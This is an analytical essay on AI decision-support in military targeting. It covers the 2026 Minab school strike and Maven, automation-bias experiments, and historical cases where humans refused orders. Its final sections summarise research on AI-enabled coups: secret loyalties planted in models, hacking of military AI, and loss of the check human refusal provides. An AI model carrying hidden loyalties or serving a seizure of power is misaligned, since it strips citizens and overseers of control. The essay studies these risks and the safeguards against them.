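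Straight Arrow News explains that both databases carried warnings that some of the Iranian entries were outdated and needed review. Senior commanders approved strikes anyway, including the one on the school. Two sources told CNN's Zachary Cohen that the commanders did so for "expediency" (*US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). If so, the commanders had enough information to know they should look again and the authority to wait, but they did not meet the fourth condition, willingness to refuse.

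The warnings may also have been easy to ignore. Much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old, so a large share of the entries may have carried the same warning. A warning attached to hundreds of entries does little to help commanders pick out the one that is a school. They could still have treated it as a reason to order new pictures or take the site off the first day's list.

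Staff then fed the Minab entry into Maven with its old classification, along with other potential targets, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Some people at Central Command expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not flag the old classification. The first condition failed again, though less obviously, because these staff lacked accurate information about which checks had taken place, as well as information about the building.

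In earlier conflicts, staff took hours to prepare a list of proposed targets. With Maven, much of that work took several minutes. The second condition was clearly less well met, but it is harder to say how much this mattered. Some of the work saved was matching targets to the operation's aims, which doesn't require anyone to find out whether a building is a school. The extra hours would have given people more chances to notice something odd, but nobody had set them aside for verification.

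No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site, so none of the five conditions could hold for that review. Staff cuts under Hegseth were one reason, and planners had also decided not to involve the civilian-harm team. A specialist would have mapped the civilian surroundings and looked for safer ways to attack. The review was optional, so nobody broke a rule by skipping it.

Central Command did vet targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone began the formal optional process for this one. Reviewers normally check targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. According to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), a reviewer who saw something odd could send the target for computer analysis, which compares old and new satellite images in fine detail. The software could help only if the reviewer was already suspicious, and there was little to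 raise suspicion without a current image beside the old one, so the first condition was again not met.

A three-star officer usually approves such targets, but the public accounts do not show who approved this one. Early accounts also differed on what the target was. In March, one person familiar with the strike told the Washington Post that the building was on the list as a factory. Another knew only that there was an arms depot in the area.

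### The pace of the first day

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, but that figure doesn't measure how quickly they checked the targets. Staff had been collecting some of them for decades and added hundreds more in the weeks before the war. The first day's list had to be validated before the strikes began, so the deadline for the whole list harmed validation more than the pace of the strikes did.

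Staff had to validate some of the later targets during the war. By 11 March, Central Command had counted 5,500 targets hit, an average of about 460 a day. Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports of about 5,000 targets in the first 96 hours. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless the second includes Israeli strikes or the American pace fell sharply after the fourth day. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI tools could cut work that took hours or days to seconds, and that people would always make the final decisions on what to shoot.

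Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m. Teachers in Minab started calling parents to come and collect their children, and at 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country were closing. The missiles hit the school at about 10:45, according to the provincial governor, while some parents were still on their way.

### Whether AI caused the error

Within two weeks of the strike, investigators had looked into whether AI models or other data-processing software were to blame. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause and that the strike probably resulted from ordinary human error. A week later, Albergotti reported the same conclusion from former officers and people familiar with the campaign. He added that software might have prevented the disaster, because it can take in far more public information than analysts can.

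By September the emphasis had changed. Officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that some staff at Central Command had relied too much on the AI in Maven. They also cited the old intelligence, the rushed schedule and the cuts to civilian-harm staff, and said no single decision had caused the strike.

These accounts can be reconciled. In March, officials considered whether software had mistaken a school for a naval building. There is no public evidence that it did, since people had given the building that label years earlier. In September, officials described people who trusted software to catch the mistake. Software that did not cause an error can still make it more dangerous if people stop checking the target because they think the software has already done so.

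Palantir denies fault. A spokesperson said it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the data, but said that users of such tools often develop expectations that differ from the contract. It is still unclear why users expected Maven to identify deficiencies in the intelligence. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and a person familiar with it said it has already caught some. This suggests that such a check was technically possible, but doesn't establish that Palantir had promised one.

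Woodcock and Dorsey argue that the real harm came from speed, because AI quickly turned a dormant database error into a target and removed the friction that gives people a chance to doubt. This is persuasive for the last days of February, but the error had already lasted seven years with that friction in place, through several reviews by people who were not preparing for a war.

In 1999, before Maven existed, the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese citizens. The CIA had used outdated maps and wrongly identified the embassy as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, much as some staff in 2026 seem to have trusted a program.

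Most plausibly, the stale entry caused the mistake, and haste was the main reason nobody corrected it in time. Overreliance on Maven made correction less likely, but the public evidence doesn't show by how much. The Pentagon's report might settle this. Officials said in September that it had been nearly complete for months, and in October that they intended to hold it back until after the midterm elections at the earliest (The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). The elections took place on 3 November, and the report was still unpublished in early December. The newest analysis, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), quotes no new findings about the school. Former officials told O'Connor that AI systems in the war had largely worked as programmed, but that the people using them may have been unable to keep up.

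### What slower work would have caught

Extra time would have helped only if staff had used it to look beyond the file. A second lawyer given the same description would probably have reached the same conclusion. Staff could have spent a week on the collateral damage estimate and still not counted the children. If they had searched the no-strike list again, they would have been checking the same neglected database.

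A current satellite picture would have been more useful, especially beside one from before 2013, but someone would still have had to interpret it. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* reports that targeting officials used a seven-year-old image that did not show the school. That image would date from about 2019, after the painted walls and football pitch were visible to commercial satellites. Either the image was older than reported, or it was too coarse, or nobody recognised what it showed. If nobody recognised it, a newer image might also have been misread unless someone had compared it with an older one.

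An internet search might have been enough to identify the school. It had a website, and Reuters also found it in Iranian business listings. Searching for ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, or one working day for 21 people. Some targets would have no online presence, and an enemy could create a false one, but a match with a school would at least have been a reason to pause and investigate.

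Fully updating the intelligence takes much longer. When relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, American agencies needed more than a year to update critical information on several thousand targets there. They could not have done the same for Iran in a few weeks, but they could have run a quick search on every target and done a full update only for those that raised doubts. Connecting the analyst's tool to the main database would have taken even less work, and would have worked however quickly targets had to be checked.

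How much checking was feasible also matters legally. In September, United Nations investigators found that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target and that this failure "went beyond negligence". They had reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. A Just Security analysis published before the reports of bypassed warnings also found the failure to verify probably unlawful, but doubted that it amounted to a war crime, which generally requires intent. The warnings weaken the defence that nobody could have known, although someone could know that an entry was old without knowing that the building was a school.

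Commanders could also have attacked fewer places on the first day. A fixed building with an outdated entry would still have been there on the second or third day, after someone had checked it. The military disadvantage of waiting was that people and equipment might have left the naval base once the war began. The delay would also have given parents time to take their children home from the school next door.

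## Approving a strike on a machine's advice

After staff validate a target, a commander must apply the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions to the proposed strike. The commander must then decide whether to attack at all, and no rule determines that decision.

The law of war permits attacks on military targets but does not require them. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, points out that armed forces often leave lawful targets alone, for moral or practical reasons or because they can't attack them all. Shereshevsky and a fellow lawyer, Yuval Shany, argue that targeting software lets forces attack more of these targets, so they could cause far more destruction without breaking any rule. One remedy they discuss is to presume a software-assisted strike unlawful if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold, but an enemy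 might respond by moving more of its troops among civilians.

A commander using software like Maven may see a marked object on a map, a short description, a casualty estimate and a list of weapons that could reach the target in time. In experiments with military officers and defence civilians, Roblyer (2009) found that support for a planned attack rose with the value of the target and fell with the number of expected civilian deaths. That is how proportionality should work, provided the estimates are right.

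Approving a strike is a narrower task than originating one. An officer who originates a strike starts with an aim, such as cutting off a unit's fuel, and can consider bombing the depot, blocking the road or waiting. An officer who approves a strike is given a proposal to bomb the depot. War on the Rocks (2026) describes ordinary automation bias as a commander seeing several plausible targets and choosing the wrong one because the software recommended it. But software that structures the decision in advance can also remove an option before the commander sees it, and warning officers about automation bias can't restore that option.

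### The Kabul strike of August 2021

People can also convince themselves to carry out a bad strike that no software recommended. On 29 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, an American drone strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after a team watched one car for eight hours. The official accounts describe people misreading intelligence and video, and mention no AI recommendation.

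Three days before the strike, an attack at the airport had killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans. General Kenneth McKenzie, then head of Central Command, described what followed in a briefing published by U.S. Central Command (2021). In the 36 hours before the strike, commanders received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about further attacks, some of it conflicting. Several reports mentioned a white Toyota Corolla. At 8:52 a.m. a white Corolla stopped at a compound that analysts had linked to ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State. As many as six drones were watching the compound, and the team began to follow the car.

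The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker. He spent the day picking up and dropping off passengers, and stopped twice at a compound that turned out to house an aid organisation's office. Much of what he did seemed to fit the theory. His passengers unloaded bags and jugs at about the time that new intelligence described an ISIS-K leader dropping off supplies. In the afternoon, men loaded the boot with items that analysts took for explosives. Someone had also handed over a computer bag, and the airport attackers had used one too, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reports.

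At 4:51 p.m. the Corolla pulled into a compound about three kilometres from the airport, the closest it had come all day. The team chose to fire while it was stationary, to reduce the danger to bystanders, and the missile hit at 4:53. The team had reported only two adult men. Lieutenant General Sami Said, who led the later investigation, said a careful study of the video showed signs of a child at the compound two minutes before the launch.

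McKenzie insisted that this "was not a rushed strike", but later in the same briefing he spoke of "extreme time pressure". Both descriptions are fair, because the team had eight hours to decide whether the car was dangerous but only about two minutes to see who was near it at its last stop.

Said's team interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved. According to the Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), they found no violation of law and attributed the deaths to execution errors, communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes. The support teams operating the drones could add context only through a text chat. Said thought the intelligence was probably sound and the mistake was connecting it to this car and this house. One of his proposals, according to Dawn's *US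 watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike that killed 10*, was to give some people on a strike team the job of questioning its conclusions.

The belief persisted after the strike. Analysts reported possible civilian deaths within minutes of the strike and concluded within three hours that at least three children had died, according to New York Times reporting relayed by Common Dreams. Three days later, General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, still called the strike "righteous".

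AI advice should therefore be compared with what people actually do, including after hours of careful watching. Software that detects people in video might have flagged the child, but software that scored the car against all 60 reports might have given it a high score and made the team more certain.

### Following bad advice

Most experiments on this subject test whether people follow advice they can see and judge for themselves. An early study, Holbrook, Holman and Clingo's *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), had volunteers distinguish enemy combatants from civilians in a simulated drone operation. A robot then gave its opinion, and the volunteers made a final choice. The Houston Herald reports that the first experiment had 135 participants and the second had 423.

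The volunteers had reason to be careful, because they were first shown pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a drone strike. UC Merced's *Study: People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI* reports that their first choices were right about 70% of the time. After the robot's unreliable advice, their final choices were right only about 50% of the time, no better than guessing between the two possible answers. Holbrook and colleagues found that it made no difference whether the robot was physically present or on a screen, and that a more human-like appearance had only a modest effect.

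How much people know about AI also seems to matter. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. People with the least background in AI tended to distrust it, while those with a little tended to trust it too much. This bias levelled off among people with more background. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both factual questions about AI correctly, so background at the upper end mostly reflects how much people had used AI or heard about it.

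In May 2025, researchers repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* compares the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. Each person classified ten aircraft, and the researchers randomly assigned correct or incorrect advice.

On the easier images, where participants could check the advice against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of the trials with AI advice, and the public did so in 9.0%. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. The researchers estimated from their model that, when the AI was wrong, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

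The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of the practice images right while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing. The gap between the groups' survey results remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and AI background. It could come from military training, but cadets also differ from other young people in ways the survey didn't measure, and they took the survey three years after the public did. A second lieutenant's judgement in a classroom exercise also differs from a general's in a war.

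### Rejecting good advice

Ignoring correct advice can also kill civilians. *What is Human in Judgment?* describes how the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting the combat system's correct identification of the plane.

The same experiment's rejection rates for correct AI advice, 44.4% among cadets and 45.1% among the public, are probably misleading as a measure of how often people overruled a machine that was right. They seem to count everyone who kept their first answer after correct advice, including people who had been right from the start. The cadets' figure covers 516 trials. If 236 cadets each saw five easy images, and four-ninths of those images came with AI advice, the total would be about 524, so the researchers do not seem to have limited the count to disagreements.

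Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 officer cadets in Australia in 2024 for *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* Each cadet watched 12 video clips in the role of a gunner protecting a patrol, with orders to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had correct or incorrect labels like those produced by image-recognition software, and others had none. Neither the presence of labels nor their accuracy made a statistically significant difference to the cadets' decisions.

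The researchers had warned participants that the labels could be wrong, which may have led participants to ignore them altogether. In the full report on the experiments, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) limit the conclusion to fairly simple situations in which operators feel confident in what they see.

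That confidence was sometimes misplaced. The published coefficients imply that, in the higher-resolution version of one set of clips, participants decided correctly about 93% of the time when the approaching person carried a rifle, but only about 29% of the time when the person carried a camera. Most errors in those clips were therefore shots at someone who posed no threat. Good advice could have prevented many of these errors, but with only 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

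The largest study of military personnel is *Black Box Warfare* (2026). Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, especially when expected collateral damage was high. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias.

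This is the best evidence against the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a computer recommends. But the experiment compared software with human officers, and people can trust both too much, as the Kabul team did with its own analysis. A lower approval rate is an improvement only if the additional recommendations refused are bad ones. The result also seems inconsistent with the reported 20-second approvals in Gaza. Officers there may have approved strikes quickly because their superiors were demanding more targets, a pressure that is hard to reproduce in an experiment.

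Senior officers also express caution about AI. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about AI for strategic decisions. The officers trusted it more for non-lethal purposes, and when it was precise and subject to some human control and international oversight. The survey shows which features officers want in an AI system, but officers who state these preferences may still approve strikes quickly when the target list is long.

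### What makes people rely on software more or less

Explanations can increase reliance. In the Israeli study, giving participants more detailed information eliminated the gap between software and human officers. Explanations also led to more thoughtful evaluation, according to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*. A commenter on the post described the added information as three points of source data for each strike, and noted that vengeful feelings towards the enemy made approval more likely.

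An explanation of a machine's recommendation can expose a mistake or make it more persuasive. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which reports that explanations can encourage misplaced trust when they are too simple or demand too much mental effort. The most effective designs made people verify the output independently. To tell which effect explanations have, researchers would need to attach them to both right and wrong recommendations and see whether they lead people to approve fewer of the wrong ones.

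Claims about testing also change behaviour. West Point cadets switched their answers 8.5% of the time when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. The public hardly distinguished between the two. The researchers regard the cadets' response as well-calibrated trust, and in ordinary life it would be sensible. But the researchers set the accuracy of the advice at random, so the cadets put more trust in a "tested" adviser that was no more reliable than the other. A commander who hears that a targeting system has passed its tests might do the same, even if the tests never covered old database entries like the one at Minab.

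As software improves, its remaining errors can become harder to catch. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, also cited in *What is Human in Judgment?*, found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Someone who has accepted 200 correct recommendations in a row has little reason to examine the next one closely. The advice in the West Point experiment was wrong about half the time, so the experiment may understate how much people would come to rely on a system that seldom fails.

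There is much less evidence on time pressure. The West Point researchers gave people either ten or seven seconds, but they also changed how much of the aircraft was visible, so nobody can separate the two effects. None of these experiments varied workload on its own, which is a serious gap because armed forces want the software largely so that they can make more decisions in less time.

The evidence on training comes mainly from comparing trained and untrained people. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) draws on case studies of Tesla's Autopilot, airliners and military air defence, and recommends training along with better design and procedures. Randomly assigning officers to different courses would give stronger evidence.

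All of these studies also leave out most of what makes refusal hard in practice. Participants were volunteers who knew that nobody would die. The cadets received bonus points worth 0.1% of their course total for taking part. In a headquarters, several colleagues may already have endorsed the target, a superior may be waiting for a decision, and an officer who refuses may have to explain why afterwards. Real stakes could make people more careful than they were in the experiments, but the chain of command could make them more compliant, and the experiments can't show which effect is stronger.

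### The Air Force trials of 2025

Software can also propose how to carry out an attack. The US Air Force tested this in a 2025 series of trials called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Military staff and software solved the same kinds of planning problem, such as which aircraft and weapons to send against a set of targets. The results appear in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), and in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* and *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, both by Henley, an Air Force public affairs writer.

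| Trial | Staff alone | Software | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | Baseline | About seven times faster | No more mistakes than staff |
| DASH 2 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Accuracy "on par" with staff, but some plans unworkable |
| DASH 3 | About 19 minutes | Under one minute | 97% of the best tool's plans workable, against 48% for staff |

The mistakes in DASH 2 were hard to spot. Major General Robert Claude told Breaking Defense that they were things like a plan failing to use the right sensor for the weather. He blamed them on developers having only two weeks to build the tools, and said people would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future.

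Checking the plans could take up much of the time saved. If an officer needs one minute to examine each of ten plans, the decision takes ten minutes instead of eight seconds, which is still less than the 16 minutes staff need to write three. But two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. Henley mentions one case in which 70% of recommendations were valid, and a single adjustment would have raised that to more than 90%. At 70%, about 90 of 300 plans would be faulty. Nobody would read all 300, so the officer would depend on the software to choose a few to show.

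The DASH 3 result is impressive, even though it compares the best tool with typical staff. A commander whose staff produce workable plans less than half the time has good reason to want help. But the simulation could not fully include weather, the source of Claude's example, so people introduced effects such as airfield closures by hand, Henley reports. The 97% figure is therefore weak evidence about whether developers had fixed that kind of mistake.

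The published results concern whether the aircraft, fuel, timing and weapons in a plan fit together. They do not show whether a workable plan was a good idea, or whether commanders noticed the faulty plans and chose well among the sound ones. One participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, was sceptical at first but came to see the software's output as a good starting point, with some plans "about 80% solutions". Using the output as a starting point seems safest, because staff who have to finish a plan will probably find more of its faults than an officer who only has to accept it.

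### Whether the commander's responsibility is enough

Armed forces argue that none of this changes who decides. An article on the Israeli military in the legal journal *JUSTICE* says that, as a basic principle, only a military commander can make the final decision to use force. On this view, systems like the Gospel support human judgement, and the usual checks still apply however quickly the software suggests a target. The article also argues that human involvement makes decisions more accurate and leaves somebody accountable for mistakes.

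The argument that commanders decide better with more information is persuasive when the information is new. A fresh drone picture, or a tool that detects people near the target, gives a commander a new reason to refuse the strike, but a faster summary of the same file does not.

Holding a commander responsible is a weaker safeguard. McKenzie accepted full responsibility for the Kabul strike, but only nearly three weeks after the deaths. The prospect of blame can only make a commander take existing doubts more seriously before a strike, so it would not have revealed the child in the compound.

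The law and military doctrine are also unclear about how much care they expect. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, points out that Australian targeting doctrine does not yet specify what standard applies to a soldier who acts on an AI recommendation. An officer might reasonably believe that accepting the output of an approved system is enough. Orders could specify what the commander must personally examine before approving a strike, such as the date of the latest image and whether the sources are independent. A commander could then be held to account for skipping a required check, which is a more definite failure than having trusted the software.

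## Carrying out the order, or refusing to

After a commander approves a strike, other people have to carry it out. A pilot can break off an attack, a gunner can ask whether the coordinates are right, and a soldier can refuse to fire. They usually rank well below the commander, but they often have the latest view of the target, and the commander cannot easily fire the weapon without them.

Governments depend on soldiers and police to carry out their orders. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how AI could erode human influence over institutions, describes two ways this dependence limits a government. Soldiers may overthrow a government that badly harms the population they come from, or let others overthrow it. Soldiers and police can also refuse particular orders. Much of this restraint leaves no record, because a ruler who expects the army to refuse may never give the order.

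### A narrow duty to refuse

*The Discipline of Refusal* (Shulkitas, 2026) explains that American officers learn to refuse certain orders outright, such as orders to fire on non-combatants or to take no prisoners. A soldier on trial for a crime can argue that he was following orders, but the defence fails if he knew the order was unlawful or if "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known.

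Few orders are that obvious. Maurer (2026) points out in *Congress Must Define ‘Unlawful Order’ Under Military Law* that American military law has no exact definition of an unlawful order. Courts presume that an order is lawful, and anyone who disobeys takes the risk of being wrong. The military has a strong professional norm of refusing unlawful orders, but the law sets no specific criminal penalty for failing to refuse one.

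Maurer's example is a drone operator who receives an order to fire at a boat allegedly carrying drugs. The United States carried out at least 35 such boat strikes in 2025, and most expert commentators thought them illegal. But the order reaches the operator through the normal chain of command and concerns a military mission, so nothing in the court-martial manual marks it as unlawful. An order to kill shipwrecked survivors would be different, because the law plainly forbids it. A classified Justice Department memo also makes it very hard for troops to refuse orders in this campaign, according to ABC News' *Can military members refuse orders?*

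An unlawful plan can also reach crews as a series of ordinary-looking orders. In April 2026 President Trump threatened to destroy every bridge and power plant in Iran. More than 100 international law experts considered this a threat to commit war crimes, according to International Business Times UK's *Retired US General Says US Military Leaders Are Duty-Bound To Reject Illegal* (2026). But a single crew would have received an order to destroy one bridge, and a bridge that carries military supplies can be a lawful target.

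In a poll of 818 active-duty troops, UMass Amherst (2025) found that 80% understood their duty to uphold the law even against orders. Recognising when that duty applies is harder. Maurer suspects, from his own service, that troops are least likely to question an order when the task is routine and the order comes from someone they trust who is much more senior. Targeting software could make troops less likely to question an order to strike, because striking the next item on an approved list looks like routine work.

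Maurer wants Congress to define unlawful orders and make it an offence to issue or obey one. For orders that are lawful but seem to damage the constitution, Shulkitas proposes that officers object in writing and send a copy to an inspector general, while the commander keeps the final decision. Neither reform would do much unless officers could object without fear of retaliation, which is the central demand of *When Military Leaders Fear Speaking Up, Everyone Is at Risk* (Baumgartner, Chamberlin and colleagues, 2026).

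### Hugh Thompson at My Lai

On 16 March 1968, American soldiers of Charlie Company killed at least 175 to 200 Vietnamese men, women and children at My Lai. That estimate comes from the Army's inquiry, as given in Digital History's *Summary of Peers Report*, and rests only on American testimony. Other evidence suggested that more than 400 people died in the wider village. The company's captain had led his men to believe that only the enemy would be there, and had also appealed to revenge.

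Hugh Thompson was flying a scout helicopter overhead. In his own account, *Hugh Thompson*, he recalls seeing only one armed man all day, and bodies everywhere. When he marked a wounded woman with smoke so that soldiers would help her, a captain walked up and shot her. Thompson landed beside a ditch full of wounded people and asked a sergeant to help them. As he took off, his gunner saw the sergeant firing into the ditch.

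Thompson then saw civilians sheltering in a bunker. Soldiers nearby told him they would get the civilians out with a hand grenade. He asked them to wait, coaxed out nine or ten people, and persuaded the pilot of an escorting gunship to fly them to safety in two trips. According to later accounts, he also told his crew to fire on the Americans if they attacked the civilians.

Thompson was a warrant officer from another unit and had no authority over the soldiers on the ground. He could save those people because he had seen enough to know what was happening and had a helicopter, a loyal crew and gunships that were not under Charlie Company's command.

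His report to his superiors achieved less. It probably came too late to end the massacre, though people often credit it with doing so. He made it shortly before noon, and the inquiry found that the last platoon had probably stopped killing at about 10:30. His earlier radio calls may have helped to end the killing. His superiors passed a weakened version of the report upwards. The brigade commander interviewed him, then reported that 20 civilians had died by accident. The division commander cancelled an order to send troops back to count the dead. No member of the two companies involved reported the crimes, although many had taken no part in them.

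A court-martial later sentenced Lieutenant William Calley, who led one of the platoons, to life in prison. He was free after three and a half years, according to ABA Journal's *Sept. 5, 1969*.

### Leipzig and Moscow

In October 1989 the East German government wanted to end the weekly protests in Leipzig and openly threatened to use firearms, according to Museum in der Runden Ecke's *October 9, 1989*. On 9 October at least 70,000 people marched, while 8,000 security personnel were waiting in the city.

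That afternoon the conductor Kurt Masur had called three senior local Communists to his home and warned them that shooting could start a civil war. They agreed on an appeal for calm, which local radio broadcast, as the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported. According to the Museum in der Runden Ecke, the police chief suggested a retreat, and Erich Honecker, the national leader, was unavailable. Helmut Hackenberg, who headed the party's local operations staff, ordered the forces not to act unless the marchers attacked. He telephoned Egon Krenz, the Politburo member responsible for security, to ask whether to break up the march at the railway station as planned, but events decided the matter before he had an answer, according to an article published by Chronik der Mauer, a German history site.

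Hackenberg knew that the marchers were peaceful and too numerous to push back. He had the authority to hold his forces in place, and the leaders in Berlin could direct those forces only through officials like him. He decided not to act, rather than mutinying, and the size of the crowd explains much of that decision. DW, the German broadcaster, suggests that the crowd was so large that it overwhelmed the security forces. A smaller march might have ended in bloodshed.

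In Moscow two years later, elite units held back. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and tried to take power. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, resisted from the Russian parliament building. The plotters planned for two KGB special units, Alpha and Vympel, to storm it in the early hours of 21 August. Officers who scouted the building found huge crowds around it and believed they could capture it, but only by killing a great many people. The units did not attack, army commanders also held back, and the coup collapsed that day.

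Alpha's men had reason to be cautious. In January they had helped seize the television tower in Vilnius, where Soviet forces killed 14 civilians, and the politicians in Moscow had then denied responsibility. The refusal mattered because few units had the training for such an assault, and the plotters had no replacements ready. Participants disagree about who refused first and whether a final order ever came, and once the coup had failed, everyone involved had good reason to say they had refused.

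Yeltsin faced the same problem in October 1993, when he wanted to remove rebellious legislators from the same building. Alpha and Vympel hesitated again, but this time tank crews shelled the building.

### The doubts of the Kunduz aircrew

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130U gunship fired on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for half an hour. Doctors Without Borders (2016) reports that the attack killed 42 people, including 14 of its staff. The intended target was a Taliban-held compound about 400 metres away.

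Government Executive's *US Blames Tech for Hospital Strike. But There’s More To The Story* (2016) reports that the crew had taken off early, without a full briefing or the coordinates of protected sites. After they dodged a missile, their equipment placed the correct target coordinates in an empty field. They saw a large building nearby that roughly fitted the description of the target.

The aircrew in the Kunduz airstrike had doubts and repeatedly asked the ground team for confirmation. *Aircrew Had Doubts in Kunduz Airstrike; Ground Team Said 'Engage'* (Sisk, 2016) recounts the exchange from the military's investigation. The crew saw nine people walking about without weapons, and the ground team replied that they were hostile. When the crew asked whether the T-shaped building was the target, the answer was "You are clear to engage," although the controller on the ground could not see the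 building.

One sensor operator realised that the location might be wrong, but he didn't have the authority to decide whether to fire. The aircraft commander did, and he approved the attack in violation of the rules of engagement. He had more direct information than the ground team, but he deferred to them because they were confident.

Headquarters could also have stopped the attack. It had the hospital's coordinates and the no-strike list, but it received the target's location only a minute before the firing began, and nobody checked that location against the list, according to The Washington Times (2015). The hospital's staff started alerting American officials at about 2:19 a.m. The gunship kept firing until about 2:38, while messages passed through several levels of command, according to U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*.

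A simple program on board could have compared the aim point with the no-strike list and blocked the gun. The military later decided to load the list into aircraft before take-off. An automatic check would probably have been more reliable than the crew's doubts for this kind of mistake.

### AI and the seizure of power

The strongest case for keeping people in this role concerns leaders who want to act illegally. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a coup today requires some soldiers to take part and others to stand aside. Established democracies rarely have coups because most soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. If AI-controlled robots and drones replace soldiers, a president or general might need no human supporters. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* had already warned in 2014 that an army of robot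 soldiers might tempt leaders to take control of the government.

Davidson and colleagues assume AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as strategy and weapons design, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. They describe four ways to turn such forces against a government:

1. A leader openly makes the machines loyal to himself. For example, developers might train robots to obey both the law and the head of state, without specifying which comes first.
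2. Somebody at the company that builds the AI gives it a secret loyalty, which passes to later systems because AI helps to design them.
3. A group with far better hacking tools than anyone else takes control of the military's machines.
4. A group uses AI to design and build its own weapons in secret, without workers who might report it.

A coup need not involve automating the whole army. Sixty troops overthrew the president of Dahomey in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. Such small forces succeed only if everyone else stays out. A coup in Gabon by 150 soldiers lasted only days because French troops intervened.

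Officials, like soldiers, can resist orders. Civil servants can resign, leak a plan or refuse to arrest an opponent. A head of state who replaced them with obedient AI could dismantle checks on his power without deploying robots in the streets.

Davidson and colleagues propose several safeguards. Developers should train military AI to follow the law and refuse orders to break it, and independent teams should test it for loopholes and hidden loyalties. No one person should command enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup. Orders to large groups of weapons could be required to pass through many human officers, or to have the approval of several senior officials, perhaps subject to a court's veto. Militaries should buy from several suppliers whose systems do not all depend on the same company's AI. Each weapon should have an off-switch that works independently of its neural network. More tentatively,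 they suggest banning fully autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens, so that only human troops could deal with a rebellion at home.

They admit that a determined leader could remove many of these safeguards. But removing them would take time and alert other people, and some leaders will attempt a coup only if the opportunity is already there.

### How much protection refusal gives

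One objection is that the human check was never strong. Refusals are rare, and the Soviet officers Stanislav Petrov and Vasily Arkhipov are famous for their restraint in nuclear crises partly because it was unusual. Commanders can also replace a person who refuses. When Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing in the spring of 1989, his superiors removed him and the army went in without him.

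But even if each person is unlikely to refuse, the possibility of refusal can still limit a ruler who needs many people. Suppose a coup requires 50 unit commanders, and each has a 5% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Real officers watch one another, so they tend to refuse together or not at all, and a single refusal may not stop the coup. Still, the plotter has to worry about all 50. If copies of one AI model control the 50 units instead, an argument that persuades one copy will probably persuade the rest.

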